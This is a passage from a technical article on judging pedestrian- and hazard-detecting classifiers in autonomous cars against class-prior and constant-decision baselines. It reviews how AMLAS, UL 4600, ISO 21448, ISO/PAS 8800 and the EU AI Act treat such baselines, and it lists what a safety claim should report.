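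The running example meets this condition when misses and false alarms count equally, but when a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, too many of the unflagged frames show a pedestrian. At that ratio, the share of unflagged frames showing a pedestrian would fall below the threshold if pedestrians appeared in fewer than 8.7% of all frames, and the flags would remain worth acting on as long as pedestrians appeared in at least 0.4%. If each class looks the same on all these roads, the developers could defend the camera's braking decisions for roads between those limits, despite its poor log-loss. The safety claim would have to include the limits, although descriptions of operating conditions more often cover weather, light and road type than how common the hazard is.

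A car that brakes at every frame doesn't move, so when always braking has the lowest cost, the car shouldn't drive in those conditions. Sudden braking can also be dangerous. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that responds to a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next junction. If it stops abruptly on the main carriageway, it may cause an accident.

A single cost ratio may therefore not suit every road. Suppose a false alarm is five times as bad on a motorway, which reduces the cost ratio from 20 to 4. On the same 1,000 frames, the total cost would be 240 for the camera, 400 for never braking and 900 for always braking. The camera would then be better than either constant decision, although its outputs had not changed. Developers should set the cost ratio for each kind of road before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose one that makes the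 classifier pass.

### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to set safety-related targets for performance and robustness, "not just generic performance measures", and they warn against relying on a single measure. The evidence has to cover variations in conditions, including combinations of them. In use, the system has to monitor the model's outputs and check that assumptions about the environment still hold. For example, if developers have shown that a detector works only in daylight, the car should measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark.

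AMLAS doesn't require a comparison with the class prior when setting performance targets, verifying the model or deploying it. This matters for one of its sample requirements, that a component identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy means the share of frames classified correctly, a program that never reports anyone would pass wherever people appear in fewer than 7% of frames. If it means the share of people found, a program that always reports someone would pass everywhere.

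The same problem can affect claims about other objects. Salay and colleagues quote another safety-case template's sample claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. A program that reported a traffic light in every image would score 100% on this measure, unless it also had to give the light's position. Salay and colleagues object instead that the template doesn't connect the 87% to its sample claim for the whole car, a limit of 89 crashes per million miles.

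UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition in March of that year, and that edition was still listed as the most recent in June 2026. According to UL, developers must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its operational design domain, whatever sensors it uses. The standard also covers metrics and *safety performance indicators*, which operators track to check whether the safety case still holds.

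But UL also explains that the standard sets no performance criteria, pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk, so beating the class prior can't be a condition for passing. The scope statement on the Underwriters Laboratories page describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of things to consider as incomplete. An assessor could therefore ask for the comparison as part of a credible argument, but a developer who left it out could point out that the standard doesn't set the class prior as a threshold.

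### The ISO documents

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function in a car isn't good enough even though nothing has broken, as when a working camera misses a pedestrian. A loss to the baseline is this kind of problem. Salay and colleagues draw on the standard's approach to hazard analysis, which identifies combinations of a driving situation, a dangerous action by the car and the reactions of other road users that lead to harm. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle, start to turn and leave the other driver no time to stop. An evaluator can use such an analysis to decide which errors to count and how serious they are, which a class-prior comparison can't establish on its own.

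*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800:2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. A draft from August 2024 has a clause called "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", where a baseline would naturally belong, but the published scope doesn't mention a comparison with the class prior.

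ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers in general. A developer who follows it still has to argue what result is good enough for a particular hazard.

There is a reasonable case against making this comparison a universal rule, because many perception systems output positions, distances or object outlines, for which a class prior alone is not a meaningful prediction. A general standard would have to define a different constant prediction for each task. This objection doesn't apply to yes/no questions, such as whether a frame shows a pedestrian, and for these the comparison takes little extra work once the test data have labels.

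### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep performance consistent throughout the system's lifecycle, and declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 15 does not require a comparison with the class prior or any other baseline.

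A declared accuracy can therefore be true and still mislead the user. On the quiet road, the provider of the running example's classifier could truthfully declare 95% accuracy, although a program that never reported a pedestrian would reach 99%. Checking for consistent accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the classifier's accuracy rises from 91% to 95% as pedestrians become rarer.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. According to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, the duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also narrows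 the definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature meant only for convenience or to assist the user doesn't count.

Article 15 would not apply directly to the car camera even after those dates. Cars come under a separate EU law on vehicle approval. The AI Act's original text applied only a few of its articles to such products, and Article 15 was not one of them. However, the Act requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. These could include a rule to report the accuracy of the best constant prediction next to every declared accuracy, without any change to the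 Act.

### What a claim should report

Until a standard asks for the comparison, developers can include it themselves. A claim about a classifier that detects a hazard should report:

- the share of inputs that contain the hazard, where this figure comes from, and the range of shares for which the claim holds
- the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, who chose it and when, and the dangers of the best constant decision
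- the normalised expected cost and, if anything downstream uses the probabilities, the normalised log-loss, both with intervals and the number of independent scenes
- the same ratios for each operating condition, including those with too little data to support a conclusion
- how the rest of the system uses the output and, if it combines several sensors, the result with this classifier's output fixed at the prior
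- a comparison with a stronger reference, such as the existing system or a human expert
- which labelled data the operator will collect after deployment, what result will raise an alarm, and what the system will do then
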